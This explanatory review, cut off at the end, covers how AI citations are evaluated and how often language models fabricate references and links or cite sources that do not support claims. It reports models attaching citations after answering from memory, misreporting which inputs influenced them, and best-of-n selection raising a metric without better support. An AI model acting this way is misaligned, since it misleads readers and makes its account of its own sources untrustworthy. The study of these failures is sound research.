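Search systems rank documents by how similar they are to a query, so they tend to find sources that are on topic. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is why many citations look right but don't support the claim. A search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" brings up papers that mention both, whether they show that the treatment works, show that it fails or study something else. Checking only that a source is on topic can catch a link to the wrong page, but it would pass all of these papers.

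The usual standard for support is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Given a source $P$ and a statement $s$, a rater asks whether it is accurate to say "According to $P$, $s$". In one of their examples, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968, so a rater can affirm that, according to the paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out.

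The statement must also be clear in context. "He was 25 years old" passes only if the conversation shows who "he" is and when he was that age. In their study, raters therefore first decided whether they understood the text. They did this without seeing the source, which might have helped them guess the meaning. They then read the source and judged whether it supported all the information in the text. One unsupported detail was enough to fail the whole text.

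Like other tests of support, AIS doesn't measure truth, and Rashkin and colleagues left source quality out of its definition. The standard also favors text that stays close to its source. Summaries by a program that copied sentences from news articles passed 99% of the time, compared with 54% for summaries based on the journalists' own highlights.

### ALCE's citation recall and precision

Human ratings are slow, so Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) built an automatic test called ALCE in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. A model receives a question and 100-word passages, and writes an answer that cites the passages. ALCE treats each sentence of the answer as a statement. The judge is an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another.

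Let $\mathcal{C}_i$ be the passages cited for statement $s_i$, and let $\phi(\mathcal{C}_i,s_i)$ be 1 if the judge decides that they jointly support the statement and 0 if not. Citation recall for one statement is

$$\mathrm{recall}(s_i)=\mathbb{1}\big[\,\mathcal{C}_i\neq\emptyset\ \text{ and }\ \phi(\mathcal{C}_i,s_i)=1\,\big]$$

A statement without a citation scores 0. The answer's citation recall is the average over its statements.

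Citation precision looks at each citation separately. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the other citations can do so without it:

$$\phi(c,s_i)=0\quad\text{and}\quad\phi(\mathcal{C}_i\setminus\{c\},s_i)=1$$

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The answer's citation precision is the average of these scores. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) combines precision and recall into citation F1, their harmonic mean.

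Suppose an answer about the invented lighthouse makes two statements. The first, "The lighthouse opened in 1871 and is 31 metres high", cites passages A and B. The second, "It got its first electric lamp in 1931", cites passage C.

| Passage | Relevant content | Precision score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opening year and height | 1 | Supports the first statement alone |
| B | Height only | 0 | Not enough alone, and A is enough without it |
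| C | An electric lamp, with no date | 0 | Doesn't support the second statement |

The citations support one of the two statements, so recall is 50%. One of the three citations scores 1, so precision is 33%, and citation F1 is 0.40.

Passage B supports half of the first statement, but ALCE has no category for partial support because its entailment model outputs only yes or no, a weakness that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Their human raters could choose "partially supports", which would have given B a score of 1 and raised precision to 67%. Under the same rule, if passage A gave only the opening year, A and B would each be necessary and score 1, so precision would rise from 33% to 67% even though A had become a weaker source.

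A different definition of precision can change the results considerably. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same answers with ALCE's metric and a revised version of it. In one setting, GPT-3.5's precision was 39.5% under ALCE's metric and 72.3% under the revised version, while its recall differed by less than three percentage points. Precision scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same definition.

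A model could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the first passage it receives and citing it. ALCE therefore also measures fluency and the correctness of the answer, and copying scores badly on at least one of them.

### How well do automatic judges agree with people?

People don't always agree on whether a source supports a statement. In the study by Rashkin and colleagues, pairs of trained raters gave the same AIS verdict in 88% to 92% of cases, depending on the task. Two of the paper's co-authors also rated 50 summaries and 50 conversational answers, and the raters agreed with them 86% of the time on summaries and 78% on answers. The co-authors were usually stricter. One disputed answer said that the musician John Mayer had created a charitable fund, but the matching sentence in the source gave only the surname. Some statements also need outside knowledge to check. For example,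 a source that gives the running times of three films supports a total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the rater knows that those films make up the trilogy.

ALCE's judge agreed with human labels 85.1% of the time on citation recall and 77.6% on citation precision. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. The judge is therefore more reliable for checking whether a statement has enough support than for checking whether each citation contributes to that support. It is an entailment model from before 2023, so these figures can't be applied to the general language models that many newer tests use as judges.

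Human and automatic scores agreed more closely when averaged over many answers. On one set of questions, ChatGPT's answers had a citation recall of 74.7% according to people and 75.3% according to ALCE. The scores diverged when Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. ALCE's score rose by 8.6 points, but the human score rose by only 4.6. Some of the selected answers apparently scored higher on the metric without having better support, which could also happen when a citation metric is used as a training reward.

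A judge can also lack the text it needs to check a citation. *MagTrace* compares each citation with the paper's abstract, because bibliographic records rarely contain more. A correct citation can therefore fail the check if the supporting evidence appears only in the full paper, such as in a table.

### Did the model rely on the source?

A model may write an answer it learned in training and then cite a source that supports it. That source may be enough for a reader who only wants to verify the claim, but it is misleading for a reader who assumes the model used it to reach the answer, because a model that looks for support afterwards may leave out sources that contradict the answer.

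Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement. A correct citation is also faithful if the model received the source and the source causally affected the statement. This differs from the faithfulness of a summary, which only has to agree with its document. If a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page with that fact, the citation looks the same whether or not the model used the page.

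Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory and then used a search program to attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, these answers were nearly as accurate as those written from passages, but their citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6%. Citations added afterwards often fail the support test. Those that pass are still unfaithful, and no check of the text can detect this.

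Wallat and colleagues looked for signs of such behavior in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They first had the model answer questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. A bare phrase supports no claim, so a model that cites sources for their content should ignore it. They ran the model again and checked whether it cited the altered document for the same phrase.

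Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That overstates the result, because 57% is how often one model cited documents altered to mislead it, and its ordinary citations may be more faithful. The model could also have taken the answer from the right passage and then cited every document containing the same phrase. The experiment is good evidence that Command R+ often cites by matching words, but weaker evidence that its answers came from memory.

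Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what leads a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to add a citation. They ran each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to cite. In a question about the capital of Uganda, the values at the word "Uganda" had a strong effect, although the question was identical in both runs. Those values apparently recorded whether the document had mentioned the same name. The values at the point where the model gave its answer mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They conclude that whether the model cites depends heavily on matching names and may be partly separate from how it finds the answer. They tested one small model on simple questions, so larger models writing long reports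 may work differently.

One way to check whether a source influenced an answer is to remove it and ask again, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) get one answer with a piece of information present and four more without it. When the first answer is the one the information pointed to, the information counts as influential if at most one of the later answers matches it, and as not influential if at least three do. Cases with two matches aren't scored. They used this method to test whether eleven frontier models correctly reported when a user's suggestion had influenced them. Each model's score is the average of two shares: the influential suggestions it acknowledged and the non-influential ones it correctly left out. Guessing gives 0.50, and the models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% of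 the influential suggestions but also credited 65% of the non-influential ones. The study tested user suggestions rather than cited documents, so it is only indirect evidence about citations.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) asks a model which document mattered most to its answer, then removes the documents one at a time to find the one whose absence changes the answer most. The paper concludes that the model's own account is unreliable.

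However, removal tests can miss a model's use of a source. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may not change the answer, even if the model used both. The same can happen when a model uses a document but could have answered from memory. Zhou and colleagues count such information as non-influential because their test measures whether the answer depends on it, not what the model did internally.

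## How often do models invent references when they write from memory?

A model that writes from memory has to reconstruct each reference from its training. In tests, models have invented anywhere from about one in ten of their references to nearly all of them. Much of that range comes from differences between the models, but the tests also differ in the tasks they use and the faults they count.

The first tests examined ChatGPT alone. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, a 2023 paper, lists six of these tests, in which 51% of 732 references were fabricated. In the paper's own test, according to Naser, GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%.

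### Four tests with different designs

Later studies cover many more models. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. The table compares their design with those of three other studies from 2026.

| Test | What the model had to supply | Web search | Main fault counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* | The missing reference in a passage | Off | The title matches no indexed paper |
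| Naser | At least eight papers on a topic | Off | Title, authors and year together score below 80 out of 100 |
| Xu and colleagues | References in a research area | Off | No title found that is more than 90% similar |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | A full entry for a paper named in the prompt | On | A field differs from the official record |

A model that can pick any eight papers on a topic can choose famous ones. The references that Naser confirmed had median citation counts between about 360 and 1,130, depending on the model, while the median paper in those fields has 50 to 100. When a model has to fill in a missing reference in a passage, the subject is fixed and the right paper may be little known. Rao and Callison-Burch gave their models the name of the paper, so the models only had to describe it.

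The same model can therefore score quite differently from one test to the next. Naser could confirm 50.6% of the references from Llama 4 Scout, one of Meta's smaller models, but in the biomedical test only 2.2% of the model's answers named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it.

### The biomedical test of 26 models

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues took 69 passages from published papers, covering ten domains from cardiology to public health. They replaced one reference in each passage with a placeholder and asked the models to supply the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year, and either a DOI or an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The models came from eight developers and were released between March 2023 and May 2026. The researchers ran each of two versions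 of the prompt repeatedly and collected 24,518 usable responses.

In 50 of the 69 passages, the researchers removed a fabricated reference that had been published, to see whether the same text would lead a model to invent one again. The other 19 passages had real references. The fabricated ones may make the test harder than ordinary writing, because a sentence that cited an invented paper may make a claim that no real paper supports. Adjusting each model's results to the planned mix of 50 and 19 hardly changed them, but that adjustment doesn't show how the models would do on ordinary passages alone.

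The researchers searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for every title. Records with a similarity of at least 0.90 were candidate matches, and a person then reviewed each one to rule out different papers with similar titles. Every response fell into one of four groups.

| Outcome | Definition | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Real title, with an identifier that leads to the same paper | 30.9% |
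| Partial match | Real title, but no identifier that leads to the paper | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | No matching title in any index | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refused to give a reference | 1.7% |

One partial match combined the exact title of a study on cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. Even a verifiable reference could have the wrong journal, year or authors. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field the researchers checked.

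These totals depend on which models were tested, and individual results varied widely. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, and Ministral 3B, a very small model, had the highest, 98.4%. But Claude Opus 4.8 also declined 52.1% of the time, saying that it could not supply reliable details. When it did give a reference, it fabricated 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered and fabricated 13.0% of the time. A refusal is better for the reader than an invented paper, but Claude Opus 4.8's low fabrication rate reflects how often it refused more than how well it remembered the literature.

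The five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses and got every field right in 31.8%. The remaining third were refusals, or real papers with a wrong detail or no working identifier. The newer models did better than the whole group, though this may be partly because their training data includes more recent papers.

Larger models gave verifiable references more often than smaller models from the same developer. Llama 4 Maverick did so in 36.5% of responses, compared with 2.2% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Open-weight models were not clearly better or worse than proprietary ones. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, fabricated references less often than 10 of the 15 proprietary models, while OpenAI's two open-weight models had fabrication rates of 78.6% and 89.2%.

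### Why the first author is often right and the others invented

Of the verifiable references in the biomedical test, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% had the right authors. Most of the faulty author lists began with the correct first author and continued with invented co-authors. A list counted as correct if its names matched the real list in order from the beginning, even if the model wrote "et al." after the first one.

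Models that are equally good at finding a real paper can differ greatly in how well they name its authors:

| Model | Verifiable references | Of these, authors correct | Correct in every field, out of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

No model did better than Claude Opus 4.6 on the last measure.

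*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) measures how often models invent names at each position in the author list, using only answers with at least one correct author. In the first position, DeepSeek-R1 invented 20.9% of names, a Claude Sonnet model 23.6% and GPT-4o 34.2%. By the tenth position, the rates were 56.6%, 56.4% and 75.5%. The models recalled the last author, who in many fields is the senior scientist, no more easily than the names before.

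The likely reason is how often each name appears in the training text. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that titles and first authors appear often, while full co-author lists are rare outside reference lists. A citation such as "Smith et al." omits every surname after the first, including the senior author's. A model that has learned the first author's name well and the others badly still has to produce the next name, and a surname common in the field is a probable continuation. This explanation fits the results, but neither study varied the training data to test it. It also has limits, because *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* found errors in every author name, including the first, for papers with fewer than 5,000 citations.

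People also get author lists wrong, but in a different way. In the computing education papers examined in *Testing Our Foundations*, by far the most common author error was a missing name, sometimes from the middle of the list. Lists in which most of the names are wrong seem to be newer. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) searched conference papers for references in which more than half of the listed authors had not written the cited work. It found none in the 2021 proceedings it checked and several in every 2025 proceedings, for a total of 46 references in 15 of 353 papers. That count includes references to works that don't exist.

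### Ten commercial models in four academic fields

Naser asked ten models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, for papers on about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight, so a model that could recall only five had to break one of those instructions.

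The published rates of "hallucinated" references run from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates include "probable" references, which make up 58.3% of the hallucinated total. When Naser had a sample of the probable references looked up, nearly all proved real. Counting them all as real narrows the range to 9.3%–23.8% and lowers the rate for all ten models together from 41.7% to 17.4%. GPT-5 nano also drops from second place to fifth in the ranking. The lower figures better estimate the share of cited works that don't exist.

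Models made fewer errors in fields with a large presence online. Under the stricter rule, the error rate was 26.6% in artificial intelligence, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate science and 50.1% in structural engineering, whose papers appear mainly in subscription journals. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found a similar pattern within psychiatry. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. That study covered only 176 references, so these percentages are rough.

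Naser's models also did worse when asked for recent advances (74.1%) than for influential papers (55.0%). All ten models showed this tendency, which makes sense if recent papers appear less often in training data. The overall rate of 41.7% is lower than both figures, so the total must include other references. These may come from a part of the study in which models picked papers from a supplied list. If so, the rates by model partly measure copying and understate how often the models fail when citing from memory.

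Invented references tend to change from one attempt to the next. Titles given by only one of Naser's models matched a real paper 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles given by three or more. Supplied lists may have inflated this agreement too. In the biomedical test, models rarely reproduced a passage's original fabrication and usually made up a different one.

A further 3,030 prompts asked only for an explanation of a topic and told the models not to cite papers, authors or references. None of the answers contained a citation. Naser concludes that models invent references because users request them, not because of an intrinsic tendency, but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction, not what they do when a user asks for a report without mentioning sources. An anecdote in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* suggests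 that a request may not always be necessary. Topaz, who led the biomedical test, was using an AI tool to polish his own paper when it inserted a fake citation. An editor caught it after several layers of peer review had missed it.

Naser also suggests that tuning a model to be helpful could make it more likely to give plausible references without good grounds, and that tuning it for caution could make it cite less. The two GPT-5 models did give the fewest references and had the lowest rates of invented ones. But the models differ in size and training data as well as tuning, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

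### Results from computer science and from models with search

Xu and colleagues collected 375,440 references and found between 14.23% and 94.93% invalid, depending on the model. They checked only titles, so a real paper with invented co-authors counts as valid. They searched the open web as well as academic databases, which helps avoid mistaking obscure papers for invented ones. As a check, they ran references from real papers through the same comparison. Only 0.4% of those fell at or below the 90% similarity threshold, compared with 50.3% of the model-written references, a difference too large for matching errors to explain.

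Rao and Callison-Burch tested bibliographic entries with web search on, so their results measure memory only indirectly. They chose famous papers, rarely cited ones, and recent ones that mostly came out after the models' training data ended. Field accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for the recent papers than for the famous ones. They conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. But search engines may also have more trouble finding new papers. One result supports this: GPT-5's accuracy on artificial intelligence papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026, although its training data ended before either group was published.

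Retrieving the complete record helps more than letting a model fill in the details. When Rao and Callison-Burch gave the models official records and had them revise their entries, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%.

### Fabricated references in published papers

In May 2026, two teams published audits of around 100 million references each. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated that 146,932 fabricated references entered four collections of papers in 2025. Topaz, Roguin and colleagues identified 4,046 fabricated references in their *Lancet* research letter, "Fabricated citations: an audit across 2·5 million biomedical papers". Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) describes the letter's method in some detail.

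| | *LLM hallucinations in the wild* | *The Lancet* audit |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and a 10% sample of journal articles from PubMed Central | Open-access articles in PubMed Central |
| Period | 2020 to August 2025 | January 2023 to 18 February 2026 |
| References checked | 111 million | 97.1 million |
| What it counts | The rise in unmatched titles since chat models came into use | Individual references that appear in none of four databases |
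| Result | 146,932 estimated for 2025 | 4,046 over the whole period |

The contrast is sharper because the larger number covers a single year, while the smaller one covers more than three. But the larger number is partly a projection, since the data end in August and Zhao and colleagues assumed the trend continued to December.

The choice of papers explains only some of the difference, because the two audits still disagree when compared on PubMed Central alone. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates that the archive accounted for 8,140 of roughly 12,700 fabricated references in August 2025, or about 64%. The estimated rate there was 0.27% of references, which comes to some 1,400 per 10,000 papers at about 51 references per paper. *The Lancet* audit found 51.3 per 10,000 in the last quarter of 2025, so the rates differ by a factor of about 27.

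Most of that gap must come from the detection rules. *The Lancet* audit checked only references that carried a PubMed identifier, which left out 28.5 million of the 125.6 million in its papers. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so an invented reference could enter the count only if it carried another paper's identifier. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* describes the audit's finds as nonexistent titles paired with identifiers for unrelated papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the researchers then used AI to separate fabrications from formatting differences such as shortened titles. They estimated how many of the flagged references were fabricated but not how many fabrications they missed, so their count is best read as a minimum.

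The estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* can include invented references of any kind, with or without an identifier, but it would also rise if anything else made references harder to match after 2022. For example, papers from 2025 may cite more works too new for the databases, although a final search of Google Scholar should have found many of these. That search also counts a title as real if several papers have already cited it, so the estimate misses invented works that have spread that widely.

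Neither audit counts references that combine a real title with invented co-authors. The biomedical test suggests that models often produce such references, so the published literature may contain many that these methods miss.

The rise in fabricated references is clearer than their total number. In *The Lancet* audit, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Xu and colleagues also found a rise, using a stricter check, in papers from artificial intelligence and security conferences. Their software flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and sixteen people spent about a month reviewing those and confirmed 739 as invalid. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025.

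### What part did the models play?

The timing of the increase suggests that language models contributed to it. Both large audits found the steepest rise from mid-2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. One reason for the delay in the biomedical literature, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, is that papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication.

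*LLM hallucinations in the wild* provides more direct evidence. Across arXiv's subfields, the estimated rate of fabricated references was higher where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing. The correlation was 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. The same relationship appeared between individual papers. The suspect references also resemble what models write in tests. They list fewer authors than real references, as the hallucinated references in Naser's study did, and many of their authors match no known researcher.

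This makes models a probable cause of much of the increase, but it doesn't show where any particular reference came from. Invalid references existed before chat models, and authors can copy them from one another. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in bibliographic entries without checking them. *The Lancet* team did not rule out deliberate misconduct or more activity by paper mills, which sell fake research articles. According to The Decoder, two authors appeared on eleven papers in one surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total. Paper mills may also use language models, so these explanations overlap.

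The audits also can't measure how often models invent references, because authors, reviewers and editors remove some of the errors before publication, and nobody knows how many of the references in a published paper came from a model. Later checks seem to catch few invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. It also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the suspect references were still there, though some of these may be real works that the databases lack. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who submit unchecked model output to arXiv, including hallucinated references, now risk a year's suspension.

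## How well do the sources support long answers written with search?

A model with a search tool can cite pages it has just found, so it has less need to invent references than a model that writes from memory. In recent audits, most links in such answers worked and led to pages on the right topic. But the pages often didn't support the claims they were cited for, and some links led to pages that had probably never existed.

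### From a working link to a supported claim

In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers published a test of 14 models. Each model worked as a research agent with web search and wrote cited answers to questions from *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), whose tasks call for long reports, and BrowseComp, whose questions have short answers. A program split each answer into sentences, matched the sentences with their links and fetched the pages. A link counted as working if the page's content loaded. A judge model then checked whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts cited to it. Facts that the page contradicted or didn't mention counted as unsupported.

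The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Questions answered with valid citations | Links that work | Pages on topic | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
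| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For all eleven proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but support ranged from 39% to 77%. Newer models did not always score higher on support. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower than Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.2.

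Two features of the method probably make the support scores too low. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the link belongs only to the last one. The judge also checks each page separately, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail on both. ALCE, the citation test described earlier, avoids the second problem by checking whether the cited passages together support the sentence.

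The percentages in the first column may also be based on only 30 questions per model, although Onweller and colleagues used 130 in total. For example, 83.3% is 25 out of 30, and no whole number out of 130 gives that figure. Differences of a few points between models could therefore easily be due to chance, but the 38-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini is probably real.

### What happens as the search goes deeper

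Onweller and colleagues also ran two models with different limits on tool calls, the actions an agent takes with its search tools. The table gives the share of claims that the cited pages supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
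| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6 between the lowest call limit and the highest, an average drop of 42 points. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 calls. But the scores for links and topics both stayed above 92% at every limit.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model that has collected many pages mixes up which facts came from which page. That is plausible, but the scoring method could also explain the drop. A model with more pages can combine several of them in one sentence, and such sentences score lower when each page is checked separately. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

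The decline is also less certain for Claude Opus 4.6. Its percentages are consistent with fewer than 50 citations at each depth, so each score may have a margin of error of about 14 points or more. GPT-5.4's overall drop is too large to be chance. Still, the results don't show that two searches produce a better report than a hundred, because the test didn't measure how much of the question each answer covered.

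### Dead and invented links

Rao and colleagues found more broken links in an April 2026 study of older models. They used existing answers to the *DeepResearch Bench* questions from two deep research products and eight models with built-in search, which contained about 23,000 links. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% were also missing from the Wayback Machine, so the study counted them as invented. The answers had been online for some time, so a few pages may have disappeared since the models cited them.

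| System | Links tested | Dead | Dead with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research systems invent links more often than models that search once (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But that conclusion depends on Gemini, which supplied almost three quarters of the deep research links. OpenAI's deep research product invented links less often than six of the eight models with ordinary search. The two Gemini systems make a better comparison because both use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the deep research version invented links almost three times as often as the other. This may be because a system working in many steps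 blends parts of the addresses it has seen. OpenAI's system may allow only links to pages it has visited, but outsiders can't check either explanation.

Four OpenAI models with ordinary search cited about 110 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of those pages. If the links had come from a search engine with an outdated index, at least some of the pages would once have existed. This suggests that the models made up addresses instead of copying them from search results.

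In a second part of the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered expert-written questions in 32 fields. Of their 168,021 links, 8.2% were dead. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and it varied more between fields for individual models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

### Letting the model check its own links

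Dead links are the easiest citation fault to correct, since a program can find them without understanding the text. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program, urlhealth, that automates the study's check for dead and invented links. They gave it as a tool to the same three models, which could then check their links, replace the bad ones and check again before giving a final answer.

On 435 of the expert-written questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, 7.5% of links were still dead because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

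The claim that every rate fell below 1% is too optimistic. In the study's breakdown for GPT-5.1, 2.4% of links failed: 0.6% were dead but had an archived copy, and 1.8% were probably invented. The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of each model's links, often because a site blocked it or required payment. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to each model's rate.

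These are still large improvements, but they concern only whether a link works. A model could replace an invented address with a real page that doesn't support the claim, and that would count as a success.

### Where the errors enter

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own task. A searcher condenses web pages into snippets or summaries, a researcher turns these into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source systems of this kind: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

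The researchers compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, not with the original web pages. An agent that accurately repeated an earlier agent's invented claim was therefore not counted as making a mistake. Mistakes included invented claims and citation faults, such as relying on an uncited note or dropping a citation. GPT-5 mini judged the sentences, and its labels matched those of human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences.

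| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copying snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, writing summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, writing chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The percentages show how often each agent's output contained a mistake. Agents that worked on one page at a time made mistakes least often. AI-Q's summaries are the exception among the searchers because each one combines all the pages found for a query. Combining sources therefore seems to cause many of the errors, which would also help explain why support falls as a model reads more pages. The choice of model matters too. TrajectoryKit runs a small open model at every stage, and its one-page summaries had far more mistakes than MS-Agent's.

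Hirsch and colleagues then traced the faulty sentences in the final reports to the agent that introduced the fault. The orchestrator accounted for 84.7% of these sentences in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, the researcher agent accounted for only 14.8%, even though it made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator.

Part of this contrast comes from the tracing procedure, which works backward from the final report and stops at the first agent found to have made a mistake. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the procedure attributes the error only to the orchestrator. Some of the researcher's faulty notes also never reach the report. The result shows that the final writer adds many errors, but not that the notes it receives are reliable.

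The systems also made different types of errors. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were invented claims, and most of the others were citation faults, which a developer can fix without changing the content. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were invented claims, often a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it. Only 7.1% of the sentences that needed a citation in TrajectoryKit's reports had adequate support. Its score for report quality was still close to MS-Agent's, so a reader judging the reports by their writing would have little reason to suspect the difference in support.

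Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions: giving the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes, and telling it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of adequately supported sentences from about 65% to 70% without lowering report quality. The standard errors were three to four points, so the gain could be due to chance. Replacing the notes also raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, which is stronger evidence that the notes were part of the problem.

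### Why benchmark percentages aren't comparable

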